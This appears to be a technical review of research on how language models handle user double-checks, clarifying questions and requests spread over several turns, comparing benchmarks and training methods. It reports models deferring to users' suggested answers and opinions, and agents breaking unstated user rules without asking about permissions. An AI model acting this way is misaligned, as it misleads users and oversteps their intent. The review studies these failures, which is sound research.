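When a user double-checks, a model should keep its right answers and give up its wrong ones. GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 corrected about half its wrong answers but also dropped about a third or more of its right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to telling right answers from wrong ones, until the user suggested 36 as the answer. It then gave 36 for 1,127 of the 2,600 unsolvable problems, although the same suggestion hardly ever changed its correct answers to solvable problems.

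Lachenmaier and colleagues think RLHF is a plausible reason why models answer when they shouldn't. They tested five finished products and didn't compare versions of a model before and after RLHF, so their experiment doesn't establish the cause. The prompt also told the models to put a final answer in a box, which may have encouraged them to produce one. Rewarding single replies rather than whole conversations is an odd explanation for bad repair in particular, since labels on single replies can already reward a good correction if the judge knows the right answer.

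*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) gives a better clue to the cause. It tested open models after each stage of training and measured how far a user's stated opinion pulled the model towards agreeing. The pull grew stronger during post-training in all four model families, and it rose most sharply, from +19 to +42, at the DPO stage of Olmo 3.1 32B. A model that agrees with opinions more readily will probably also accept false corrections more readily, though the two are not quite the same. Recent commercial models resisted leading questions better than the open ones did. Their developers may have added a training step that the open recipes lack, but the tests can't identify it.

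### How often newer models ask

Both models and tests have changed a great deal since GPT-3.5. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) makes a useful distinction between two kinds of unclear request. An ambiguous request, like the football question, has several readings. An underspecified request has one clear meaning but omits something the model needs. For example, a parent might ask how much paracetamol to give a child without mentioning the child's weight, and nothing in the wording would show that a fact is missing.

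The older models that Su and Cardie tested recognised most ambiguous questions but hardly ever asked about them, and they asked even less when given relevant Wikipedia passages. Most of these models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so their judgements of ambiguity were a poor guide to when to ask.

Most newer measurements involve agents doing long tasks. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks and a tool for contacting a simulated user, who supplied the missing fact on request. The tasks came from *LHAW* (2026), which reports results for other models with the same kind of tool. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed part of the instructions for 48 computer tasks or made it vague, then ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that manage an agent's context and tools. Nobody answered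 the agents' questions in that test.

| Source | Models | Runs with at least one question |
|---|---|---|
| Gulati and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 52% |
| Gulati and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% |
| Gulati and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% |
| *LHAW*, office tasks | Gemini 3 Pro | 18% |
| Huang and colleagues, three harnesses | GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.3 | 8.5–10.7% |
| Huang and colleagues, NullClaw harness | The same models | 26.6% |

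These figures are not comparable across studies, but they show that current models no longer all avoid asking questions, since GPT-5.2 asked in half its sessions and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The harness can also matter more than the model. The same five models asked about three times as often in NullClaw as in the other harnesses, without further training. When an agent acts on a vague request without asking, the cause may therefore be the software around it rather than the way its developer used preference labels.

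*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested how deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports, respond to incomplete requests. It sorted the responses into three groups, and for every agent the largest group was answers that didn't recognise anything was missing. When an agent did notice, it usually stated an assumption and carried on. This can be sensible, since the user can read the assumption and object, but a wrong assumption wastes a lot of time if the report took half an hour to write.

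In *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), most models became more likely to answer too early as the dialogue went on, and the effect was strongest in the smaller models.

#### Whether the questions help

Gulati and colleagues also measured how the value of an answer depends on when the agent receives it. They removed the goal from an agent's instructions and supplied it later, whether or not the agent had asked. When the goal arrived 10% of the way through, the agent completed 78% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, almost as many as with full instructions. It completed 50% when the goal arrived 30% of the way through, and 40% when it never arrived. A missing input, such as which file to use, could wait until about halfway. The samples were small, but the pattern makes sense because an agent can find a file by searching but can't find the user's purpose that way.

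When the models decided for themselves when to ask, they asked late. GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came at 50%. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which is an odd label because it asked in 52% of sessions and every task had something missing. Some of the missing details were harmless, so a perfect agent would not have asked every time, but bad timing still looks like a bigger problem than how often the models asked.

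Models that ask more often don't always gain more from each question. In *LHAW*, GPT-5.2 asked the most on every set of tasks, but Gemini 3 Pro gained the most per question on the office tasks. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate over three attempts was 47% with incomplete instructions, 78% when it could ask about them, and 100% with complete instructions.

Missing rules are the hardest case. When Huang and colleagues left the limits on an agent's actions out of its instructions, the agents finished 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with full instructions, but every finished run broke a rule the user had in mind. The agents rarely asked about permissions. They are only partly to blame, because the instructions look the same whether a rule was omitted or never existed. An agent could still learn to ask before some actions, such as opening a file of passwords, regardless of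 what the instructions allow.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, is designed to reward judgement, not the number of questions. Its tasks contain obstacles that an agent discovers only as it works. The score combines the share of questions that address a real obstacle with the share of obstacles that the agent asks about, so an agent scores badly if it asks about everything or guesses silently. On these tasks, no leading model achieved more than a fraction of its performance with complete information. When Scale AI used a version of this score as the reward in reinforcement learning, a 32-billion-parameter model asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in a kind of work it had not been trained on.

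## Why accuracy falls when a request is spread over several turns

Gulati and colleagues found that agents do worse when a missing detail reaches them late. Chat models also do worse when a user starts with a short request, even if the user eventually supplies every detail. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured this drop in performance in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by giving models the same information either all at once or piece by piece.

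In one test problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. Given all this in one message, a model can calculate that he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. When the request is split up, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add his sister, the 20 an hour, the target of 60 and finally the melting. A model that answers just before the last message will probably answer three hours and then have to abandon that answer.

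### The Lost in Conversation experiment

The team split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces like these. The instructions covered six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling other software, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables and summarising about twenty documents. GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces and revealed at most one per message, choosing whichever suited the conversation, so a clarifying question could bring out the relevant piece sooner. The team didn't tell the models that requests would arrive in parts.

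Each model also received the original request in one message and, as a control, all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list. Models kept 95.1% of their original score on the list, so splitting the request lost little information. When the pieces arrived one at a time, models scored 39% lower on average. The experiment covered fifteen models and more than 200,000 conversations, and every model, including the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost accuracy on every task. The table gives GPT-4.1's scores out of 100.

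| Task | Original request | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Software calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The scoring was lenient on models that guess. Laban and colleagues explain in the 2026 version of their paper that each conversation is scored by its best answer, so a wrong guess does not itself lower the score, and a model that responds to five messages has five chances. Accuracy still falls because the later answers, when the model has all the facts, are worse than they would have been in a fresh conversation.

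#### Aptitude and unreliability

Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each setting, which gives a set of scores $S$. Laban and colleagues use these to define

$$A=\mathrm{percentile}_{90}(S),\qquad U=\mathrm{percentile}_{90}(S)-\mathrm{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude, $A$, is roughly how well the model does in a good run, and unreliability, $U$, is the gap between a good run and a bad one. When the pieces of a request arrived one at a time, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly become less reliable rather than less able.

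The definitions make that conclusion look stronger than it is. Four of the six tasks score an answer as either right or wrong, and with ten runs, two right answers are enough for an aptitude of 100. If a model goes from ten right answers in ten to five, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The successful runs do show that models can often still solve the problem, but for a user who gets only one run, the chance of a right answer has fallen from 100% to 50%.

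Randomness in how models pick words is not the main source of the variation. With that randomness set to its minimum for both the model and the simulated user, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points on the original requests but still 29.7 in piecemeal conversations. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

#### What restores the accuracy and what doesn't

In one variant, the user ended by telling the model that its earlier answers were wrong and repeating every piece of the request. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%. Accuracy was 90.9% when the same list opened a new conversation, so the earlier conversation still lowered accuracy after the user had repeated everything. A system prompt warning that requests might be incomplete and take several turns added only about 1%.

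The length of the conversation alone doesn't explain the drop either. GPT-4o translated a document just as well when it arrived two sentences at a time, because new sentences don't change the translation of the old ones, whereas the last fact in the snowball problem changes the whole answer. Accuracy also fell sharply in a follow-up test that spread the pieces over only two messages, although its instructions were unusually complicated.

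### How newer models do

The accuracy loss is a little smaller in newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated its test on newer models and found an average drop of 33%, with some models losing only 10–20% on Python tasks.

GPT-5.2 did worse in a separate test. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used four of the tasks and put the pieces of each request in a logical order. GPT-5.2 scored above 90% on complete requests but 48.5% on piecemeal ones, below the much older GPT-4o-mini (53.6%). On Python tasks, GPT-5.2 lost more than half its accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

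Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.6-27B. Each question had a short answer, such as the birth date of the director of a film starring a certain actor, but answering it required several facts. Spreading the question over several turns lowered scores by 17% when models answered from memory and by 11.7% when they could search documents using everything the user had said. Both losses are well below the 39% loss, perhaps because a model can replace a name more easily than it can rework a program.

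Whether accuracy appears to fall depends on the comparison as much as on the model. In *SCB* (2026), a test of speech models, GPT-4o Realtime scored 76.6% when requests were given in pieces over several turns. This was lower than its score when the same pieces came in one message (81.6%), but higher than its score on the original wording (70.0%). In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' real questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 points on first questions to 59.0 on the next ones. But the follow-ups are different questions, and the score may have fallen only because they are harder.

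### Possible causes

Critics of single-turn training would blame the model's early guess on the short horizon, meaning that training rewards each reply on its own. The early guess then spoils the rest of the conversation. If the short horizon were the whole cause, rewarding the outcome of the conversation should fix the problem, and training only the last reply should not.

If covariate shift is the cause instead, training a model on its own conversations should help a great deal, even if the reward for each reply depends only on that reply.

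Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking Contextual Inertia* that models carry bad guesses into later replies. They collected failed conversations about problems that the models usually solved from a single message, and had GPT-4o look for the source of each error. It traced 70–90% of the errors to earlier replies that were wrong or misleading. The models' last reply also resembled the one before it as closely in failed conversations as in successful ones. GPT-4o's diagnoses may not always be right, but they fit the result of repeating every piece of the request at the end.

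Liu and colleagues blame a mismatch between what users mean and how models read them. They split the model's task in two:

$$P(y\mid h)=\sum_I P(y\mid I)\,P(I\mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the conversation, $y$ is the reply and $I$ is something the user might want. The model has to infer $I$ from the conversation and then carry it out. Liu and colleagues argue that models are good at carrying out $I$, but when inferring it they fill gaps by assuming an average user. Models may also take a new detail as approval of their last answer when the user meant it as a correction. Larger models would only get better at guessing what the average user wants.

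They also call early answering a "rational strategy" that helpfulness training produces, because RLHF often penalises evasive replies. They did not test this by comparing models with different training. This could plausibly explain the first guess, particularly in this benchmark, where a wrong guess carries no penalty and the user supplies the next fact anyway. But keeping the guess after the facts have changed is not rational, and a helpfulness judge who saw the whole conversation would have no reason to reward it.

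### Rewriting the request

To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues put a second model between the user and the assistant. This mediator reads the conversation, writes a complete request in the user's voice and passes only that to the assistant. It follows rules that another model wrote by comparing failed conversations with the complete version of each request, using five examples per task. The assistant's weights don't change.

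With the mediator, GPT-5.2's score rose from 48.5% to 72.6%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's from 60.8% to 81.9%. Simpler aids did little for GPT-4o-mini, which scored 53.6% without help, 54.7% with a summary of the conversation and 56.5% with a memory system that retrieved facts about the user. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to be the main problem.

The gain doesn't establish that misread intentions are the cause, because the mediator also hides the assistant's earlier replies. Its instructions include a rule to ignore them when collecting the details. Laban and colleagues' bulleted list is a cleaner test because it contains the same fragments, with no rewriting and no knowledge of the user's habits. Models did nearly as well with the list as with the original request. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4% with the list in that experiment, compared with 73.9% with the mediator in Liu and colleagues' version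 of the same four tasks. The fragments make sense together, so any ambiguity in the first message is mostly gone by the last.

In *SeDT*, Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026) suggest that accuracy also falls because models can't distinguish relevant earlier turns from irrelevant ones. Labelling the turns by relevance, again without retraining, improved accuracy in all nine combinations of model and task they tried.

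These remedies show that a model trained with a short horizon can recover much of its accuracy when someone only rearranges what it reads, but they can't show which kind of reward led a model to guess.

### Rewarding accuracy and abstention

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of the training horizon more directly. The model holds whole conversations during reinforcement learning, so the reward at the end can change how it behaves in earlier turns. In most conversations, the user reveals every piece of the request, and the model earns a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. In about a tenth, the user stops early, and the model earns 1 for saying that it can't answer yet.

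Long conversations rarely succeed early in training, which leaves a model little to learn from. Li and colleagues therefore start with complete requests, move on to requests split into two pieces, and add another piece, up to a limit of five, whenever the average reward reaches 80% of its level on complete requests.

Before training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on requests split over several turns was 62.6% of its accuracy when the whole request came in one message. After training, it was 75.1%. The share of unanswerable requests that the model did not try to answer rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. Li and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, varying the share of training conversations that were incomplete.

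| Incomplete conversations in training | Accuracy kept on piecemeal requests | Unanswerable requests on which it abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

The row with no incomplete conversations is the best test of whether it helps to reward a model over a whole conversation instead of a single turn. That version was rewarded only for the final answer to a whole conversation, as critics of single-turn training ask. It kept somewhat more of its accuracy but abstained even less often than before.

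Li and colleagues say that an accuracy reward encourages the model to try a full solution at every turn. But their formula rewards only the last answer, so a guess at the second turn received no direct reward. A likelier reason is that the model seldom waited during training, so it had few chances to learn that waiting helps. The same problem can affect Q-values estimated from a model's own logs.

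Adding the abstention reward helped much more, and that reward doesn't need a long horizon. An annotator or a program could judge it from a single reply, because whether Jay's problem is solvable yet depends only on what the user has said so far. The reward is also easy to overdo, since at 50% the model refused nearly everything.

A model can learn to abstain more often without answering better on the final turn. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, its abstention rate on unanswerable requests rose from 33.5% to 49.0%, but its retained accuracy barely changed, at 62.7%.

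### Training only the last reply

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* takes almost the opposite approach. It gave a model requests in pieces and kept the conversations in which the model did worse than it would have with the complete request. It then used reinforcement learning to improve only the final reply, leaving the earlier turns fixed. This is single-turn training, but on conversation histories that the model itself had produced.

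The model gets a reward of 1 for a correct reply. It also gets a smaller reward if the original model would have given the reply a high probability after reading the complete request in one message. This second reward trains the model to follow its own single-turn reasoning rather than its earlier guesses.

Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on math problems given over several turns rose from 63.8% to 85.7% after training, or to 80.3% when training used only the correctness reward. DPO on the same kind of histories, with a correct reply preferred to the model's wrong one, left accuracy at 63.3%. All of these methods optimized equally far ahead in the conversation, so the horizon can't explain why only DPO failed to raise accuracy.

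The last-reply method also compared well with training on whole conversations. With the same starting model, it kept 74.4% of single-message accuracy over four tasks, against 76.4% for Li and colleagues' curriculum, which had the advantage of training on code as well as mathematics. A separate comparison tested CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues' method of rewarding simulated continuations. When mathematics problems were given piecemeal, Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.3% before training, 43.3% with CollabLLM and 65.4% with the last-reply method. This comparison is a little unfair to CollabLLM because that method teaches models to ask for information, which these users volunteer.

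Training with a short horizon can therefore teach a model to drop a bad guess. But the last-reply method doesn't teach it to avoid the guess in the first place, because the earlier replies are part of the fixed history and receive no reward.

### Found in Conversation

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) addresses both the guess and the recovery without preference labels or a reward. Its method relies on the model's existing ability to solve the problem when given everything at once.

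Training begins by fine-tuning the model on demonstration conversations. While facts are missing, the assistant in these conversations says that it needs more information or, later in the conversation, asks for the specific fact it needs. Once the request is complete, the assistant gives a correct answer that the model being trained wrote when given all the pieces of the request in a list. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini helped split the problems into pieces and word the earlier replies, but wrote none of the final answers.

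Next, the model becomes its own teacher. One copy, the student, goes through the piecemeal conversation and writes its own intermediate replies. The original model, as the teacher, sees only the list. Both then go through the same final answer token by token, and training brings the student's predictions closer to the teacher's by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(p_i^{\text{list}}\,\|\,p_i^{\text{conv}}\big)$$

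Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_i^{\text{list}}$ and $p_i^{\text{conv}}$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each possible token at position $i$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, is a symmetric measure, built from the KL divergence, of how far apart these two distributions are. This stage does not train the student's intermediate replies, although they affect its predictions.

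On piecemeal mathematics problems, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92–100% of the accuracy they originally had with the list. Llama 3.1 8B shows how much each part contributed:

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on piecemeal mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 44.7% |
| Demonstrations only | 55.6% |
| Self-teaching after deferrals from a fixed collection | 60.0% |
| Self-teaching after the model's own replies | 71.7% |

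With the list, the untrained model scored 71.5%, so the full method closed the gap. The last step changed only who wrote the intermediate replies, and it added 11.7 points, as covariate shift would predict. The test had only about a hundred problems, so the exact size of that gain is uncertain. With a little further fine-tuning, the same model's accuracy also rose from 31.4% to 62.0% on database queries and from 45.0% to 84.9% on software calls.

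This is strong evidence that recovering the lost accuracy doesn't require a long reward horizon, at least in models of this size. It also casts doubt on Liu and colleagues' claim that better training alone can't close the gap, since *Found in Conversation* uses no information about individual users. However, the training lowered the smallest model's accuracy with the list from 60.2% to 52.6%.

None of this rules out the short horizon as the original cause of the model's habit of guessing. A fix can work without removing the cause, and the demonstrations already include foresight because Chen, Wu and Leskovec decided in advance that the model should wait. Like double-turn labels, the demonstrations put knowledge of later turns into the training data, so the objective doesn't have to account for those turns itself.

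The reward's horizon probably matters more when users don't volunteer missing information. In these experiments, the simulated user eventually mentions the melting snowballs, so a model can succeed by waiting and then using all the facts. If the user mentioned them only when asked whether anything slows Jay down, a model trained only on its last reply would never get credit for asking. It would have to learn to ask from a demonstration, from a label by someone who foresaw the question's value, or from a reward that credits earlier turns for the outcome of the whole conversation.

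## Ways to reward the whole conversation

A developer can credit earlier turns for a conversation's outcome without a new training algorithm by replacing the scores for single replies with estimated Q-values. Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM this way.

### A new score for an ordinary optimiser

Their multiturn-aware reward for a reply is the average score of the conversations that could follow it:

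$$\mathrm{MR}(h_t,y_t,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(\cdot\mid h_t,y_t)}\big[R^*(h_t,y_t,f\mid g)\big]$$

Here $h_t$ is the conversation so far, $y_t$ is the reply, $g$ is the user's goal, and $f$ is a continuation of the conversation drawn from a distribution $P$. $R^*$ scores the whole conversation. If $f$ runs to the end of the conversation, this reward is the reply's Q-value.

Wu and colleagues estimate the average by simulating conversations in which GPT-4o-mini plays the user. Its prompt contains the document or solution that the user wants, and instructs it to be vague at first, save effort and make occasional mistakes, such as typing "climate chnge". From each candidate reply, the model and the simulated user continue the conversation three times, each for up to $w$ further turns, with the window size $w$ set to 2. The training conversations had about five turns on average, so many continuations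 stop before the user has a finished result.

Averaging several continuations makes a large difference. In the earlier worked example, with users who never correct a misunderstanding, the clarifying question wins 49.5% of comparisons when training compares single continuations and 81% when it compares averages of three.

The score for a conversation $c$ has a task term, a length term and an interactivity term:

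$$R^*(c\mid g)\approx S(c,g)-\min(\lambda\, n_c,\,1)+J(c)$$

$S$ compares the final document, program or answer with a reference solution. $n_c$ is the length of the conversation in tokens, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. $J$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging or interactive the assistant was. For coding and mathematics, $\lambda$ was 0.0005, so a conversation of 2,000 tokens lost one point, the same amount a correct answer earned. A clarifying question takes few tokens and a wrong program takes hundreds, so the length term can also favour asking.

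The team first had GPT-4o talk to the simulator, scored several of its replies at each turn, and continued from the best one. They then trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the best replies and another with DPO on pairs of better and worse replies. They trained each version further on its own simulated conversations, using PPO for the first and more DPO for the second. The model had to help the user recreate a published article, write a program or solve a hard mathematics problem. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

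| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Article: overlap with original | Article: interactivity | Code: pass rate | Code: interactivity | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without this training | 32.2 | 46.0 | 9.3 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 44.0 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 62.0 | 11.0 | 33.7 | 12.5 | 46.0 |
| Imitation | 35.2 | 68.0 | 11.7 | 42.0 | 13.5 | 58.0 |
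| Imitation, then PPO | 38.5 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 40.7 | 13.0 | 52.0 |
| DPO | 36.4 | 82.0 | 12.3 | 46.7 | 15.5 | 50.0 |
| DPO, then online DPO | 36.8 | 92.0 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.5 | 60.0 |

On average, the last version scored 18.5% higher than the prompted model on tasks and 46.3% higher on interactivity. These are relative gains on low scores, so the 32% gain in mathematics amounts to eight more right answers in 200.

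The gains in interactivity are larger but harder to interpret, because the training reward included a rating of interactivity. Under the judge's instructions, only an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" gets the top mark, so a model can raise its score by asking more questions, even if the answers don't help it.

Neither baseline had comparable training, so the table can't separate the effect of a longer horizon from that of fine-tuning on GPT-4o's conversations. Wu and colleagues came closer to separating the two on the article task, where they also trained models on three immediate rewards: a judge's rating of the reply's helpfulness, the task score alone, and the combined reward with $w$ at 0. Rewards that covered one to three further turns generally led to better articles, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than these did. This supports using a longer horizon, though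 only on one task and with a simulated user.

A coding example shows why the rewards differ. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply is a complete function that also removes common words, which the user didn't request. The other first asks about the user's requirements. The helpfulness judge rated the complete function higher. The task score was zero for both replies, since the function was wrong and the question contained no function. With $w$ at 2 or 3, the multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the question.

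The version trained on coding also asked for clarification more often when answering questions about short stories. It did so for 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training, but also needlessly for 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. If the model had only become more willing to ask, both rates would have risen about equally, so it did learn something about when to ask.

#### The study with 201 people

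Each crowdworker wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the original model, the prompted model or CollabLLM. Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% compared with the original model. It also reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model and by 15.6% compared with the prompted one.

The 17.6% seems to be a gap in percentage points, since 56.9% of participants rated their document very good with CollabLLM, compared with 39.3% with the original model. The published percentages are consistent with groups of about 60 people. With groups that size, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty.

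Participants had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, so the study could not test whether a good question would have let them finish in three. Ratings of the original model fell in the later turns, while ratings of the prompted model and CollabLLM rose. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another that the prompted model kept asking the same questions. There was also a complaint that CollabLLM asked for information the user had already given.

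People in the study preferred an assistant with the complete package to one without it. No group used a model trained on single replies, so the study doesn't show that the longer horizon caused this preference. Suh and colleagues later found no benefit from practice with a prompted simulator, which is another reason for caution.

### Choosing between whole conversations

Many conversations have no reference solution to score against. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* relies instead on a judge's choice between two finished conversations, and introduces an algorithm for learning from such choices, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO). It looks for the policy

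$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that the judge prefers a conversation held by $\pi$ to one held by $\pi'$ with the same opening. The best policy wins at least half the time against every rival, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. MTPO doesn't assume, as the Bradley-Terry model does, that each conversation has a hidden score. It can therefore cope with a judge whose preferences run in a circle, such as one who prefers a patient teacher to a quick one, a quick one to a thorough one, and a thorough one to a patient one.

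The Q-value of a reply becomes the probability that the resulting conversation will be preferred to another one, minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The other conversation starts from the opening message, not from the current history, so a good recovery from a bad guess is compared with conversations in which the model never guessed.

In each round $k$ the policy competes with itself, and training updates it to

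$$\pi_{k+1}(y\mid h)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid h)^{\alpha\eta}\;\pi_k(y\mid h)^{1-\alpha\eta}\;e^{\,\eta\, Q_k(h,y)}$$

The step size is $\eta$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the update keeps the new policy close to the reference policy. Replies that lead to more wins become more probable. With exact Q-values, the paper proves that the policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, with an error bound that shrinks in proportion to $1/k$. In practice, a second network has to estimate the Q-values, and every update needs two new conversations for each opening.

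A model can win most comparisons without earning the highest average reward. In the worked example, if the judge always picked the conversation with the higher reward, MTPO would lean towards answering at once, because a failed guess counts as one loss, however bad the result is for the user.

#### Teachers and students

To test the algorithm, the team had Gemini write conversations in which a teacher gives a student a lesson. The teacher doesn't know at first whether the student prefers discussion, lectures or practical work. In one lesson, the teacher insists on lecturing about the periodic table while the student keeps asking for a discussion. The judge prefers another lesson, in which the teacher agrees to try a discussion. Small T5 language models then learned to play both parts.

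The single-turn baseline used RLHF on pairs of replies to the same conversation history, and its judge was instructed to consider how each reply would affect the whole lesson. Multi-turn RLHF trained its reward model on pairs of finished lessons. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won by the first model in each row. The MTPO results are for the stronger of its two variants.

| Comparison | Flan-T5 as judge | Gemini as judge, 770M model | Gemini as judge, 3B model |
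|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 60% | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO against single-turn RLHF | 65% | 72% | 95% |
| MTPO against multi-turn RLHF | 59% | 71% | 86% |

Multi-turn and single-turn RLHF are the most closely matched pair of methods, because both learn a reward from comparisons. Judging whole lessons gave a modest advantage with the smaller model and a large one with the bigger model.

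In another baseline, the judge saw each pair of replies continued to the end of the lesson before choosing between them. The resulting model did no better than the one whose judge saw no continuation. The paper suggests that estimates of a reply's value go out of date as the policy changes. Labels that take later turns into account, including Zhang and colleagues' double-turn labels, may therefore need updating during training.

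The models were small, and Gemini supplied the lessons, the preferences and most of the verdicts. A second experiment used a simpler measure, the price a simulated car dealer obtained. MTPO learned from comparisons alone and scored 58.6, about the same as reinforcement learning on the price itself (58.4). RLHF on the same comparisons scored 53.2.

### REFUEL: two continuations of one history

Gao and colleagues wanted to train on Q-values without a second network to estimate them. Their method, REFUEL, uses pairs of conversations that share a history and split at one reply. Its derivation follows DPO's, with a Q-value in place of the reward.

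1. Let $\pi_k$ be the current policy. For each history $h$, find the policy that maximises the average Q-value minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_k$. This is the RLHF objective with a different score, so its solution has the familiar form:

$$\pi_{k+1}(y\mid h)=\frac{\pi_k(y\mid h)\,e^{\,Q_k(h,y)/\beta}}{Z(h)}$$

2. Take logarithms and solve for the Q-value:

$$Q_k(h,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(y\mid h)}{\pi_k(y\mid h)}+\beta\log Z(h)$$

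3. Have $\pi_k$ write a second reply $y'$ to the same history, and subtract. $Z(h)$ depends only on the history, so it cancels:

$$Q_k(h,y)-Q_k(h,y')=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(y\mid h)}{\pi_k(y\mid h)}-\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(y'\mid h)}{\pi_k(y'\mid h)}\right]$$

4. Nobody knows the Q-values, but $\pi_k$ can finish the conversation once from each reply. The final rewards, $R$ and $R'$, equal the two Q-values on average.

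5. Fit the right-hand side to the difference in rewards by least squares:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid h)}{\pi_k(y\mid h)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid h)}{\pi_k(y'\mid h)}-(R-R')\right)^2\right]$$

The policy $\pi$ that minimises this loss becomes $\pi_{k+1}$, which generates new conversations for the next round.

Squared error removes the problem of the user's luck. In the worked example, let $y$ be the clarifying question and $y'$ the direct answer. The difference $R-R'$ is 0.9 in 49.5% of pairs, −0.1 in 46% and −1.1 in 4.5%. Least squares fits the weighted average, 0.35, which is exactly how much better asking is.

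#### Results by turn

Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for two rounds, with Llama 3.1 70B playing the user and an existing reward model scoring each finished conversation. They also trained versions with the same kind of regression loss but with conversation histories from a dataset, a reward for the last reply only, or both. As in their DPO comparison, the table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged each version better than the starting model.

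| Histories | Reward covers | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Last reply | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Dataset | Rest of the conversation | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Model's own | Last reply | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Model's own | Rest of the conversation (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
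| Llama 3.1 70B, for comparison | | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Extending the reward to the rest of the conversation added 2.7 points with dataset histories and 2.4 with the model's own. Switching to the model's own histories added 2.7 points with the shorter reward and 2.5 with the longer one. The reward's horizon and covariate shift (the mismatch between dataset histories and the model's own) therefore mattered about equally here. With 500 test conversations, these gains could be due to chance, but the longer horizon also raised the average score with two other losses, by 1.1 points for DPO and 5.9 for a reinforcement learning method called RLOO.

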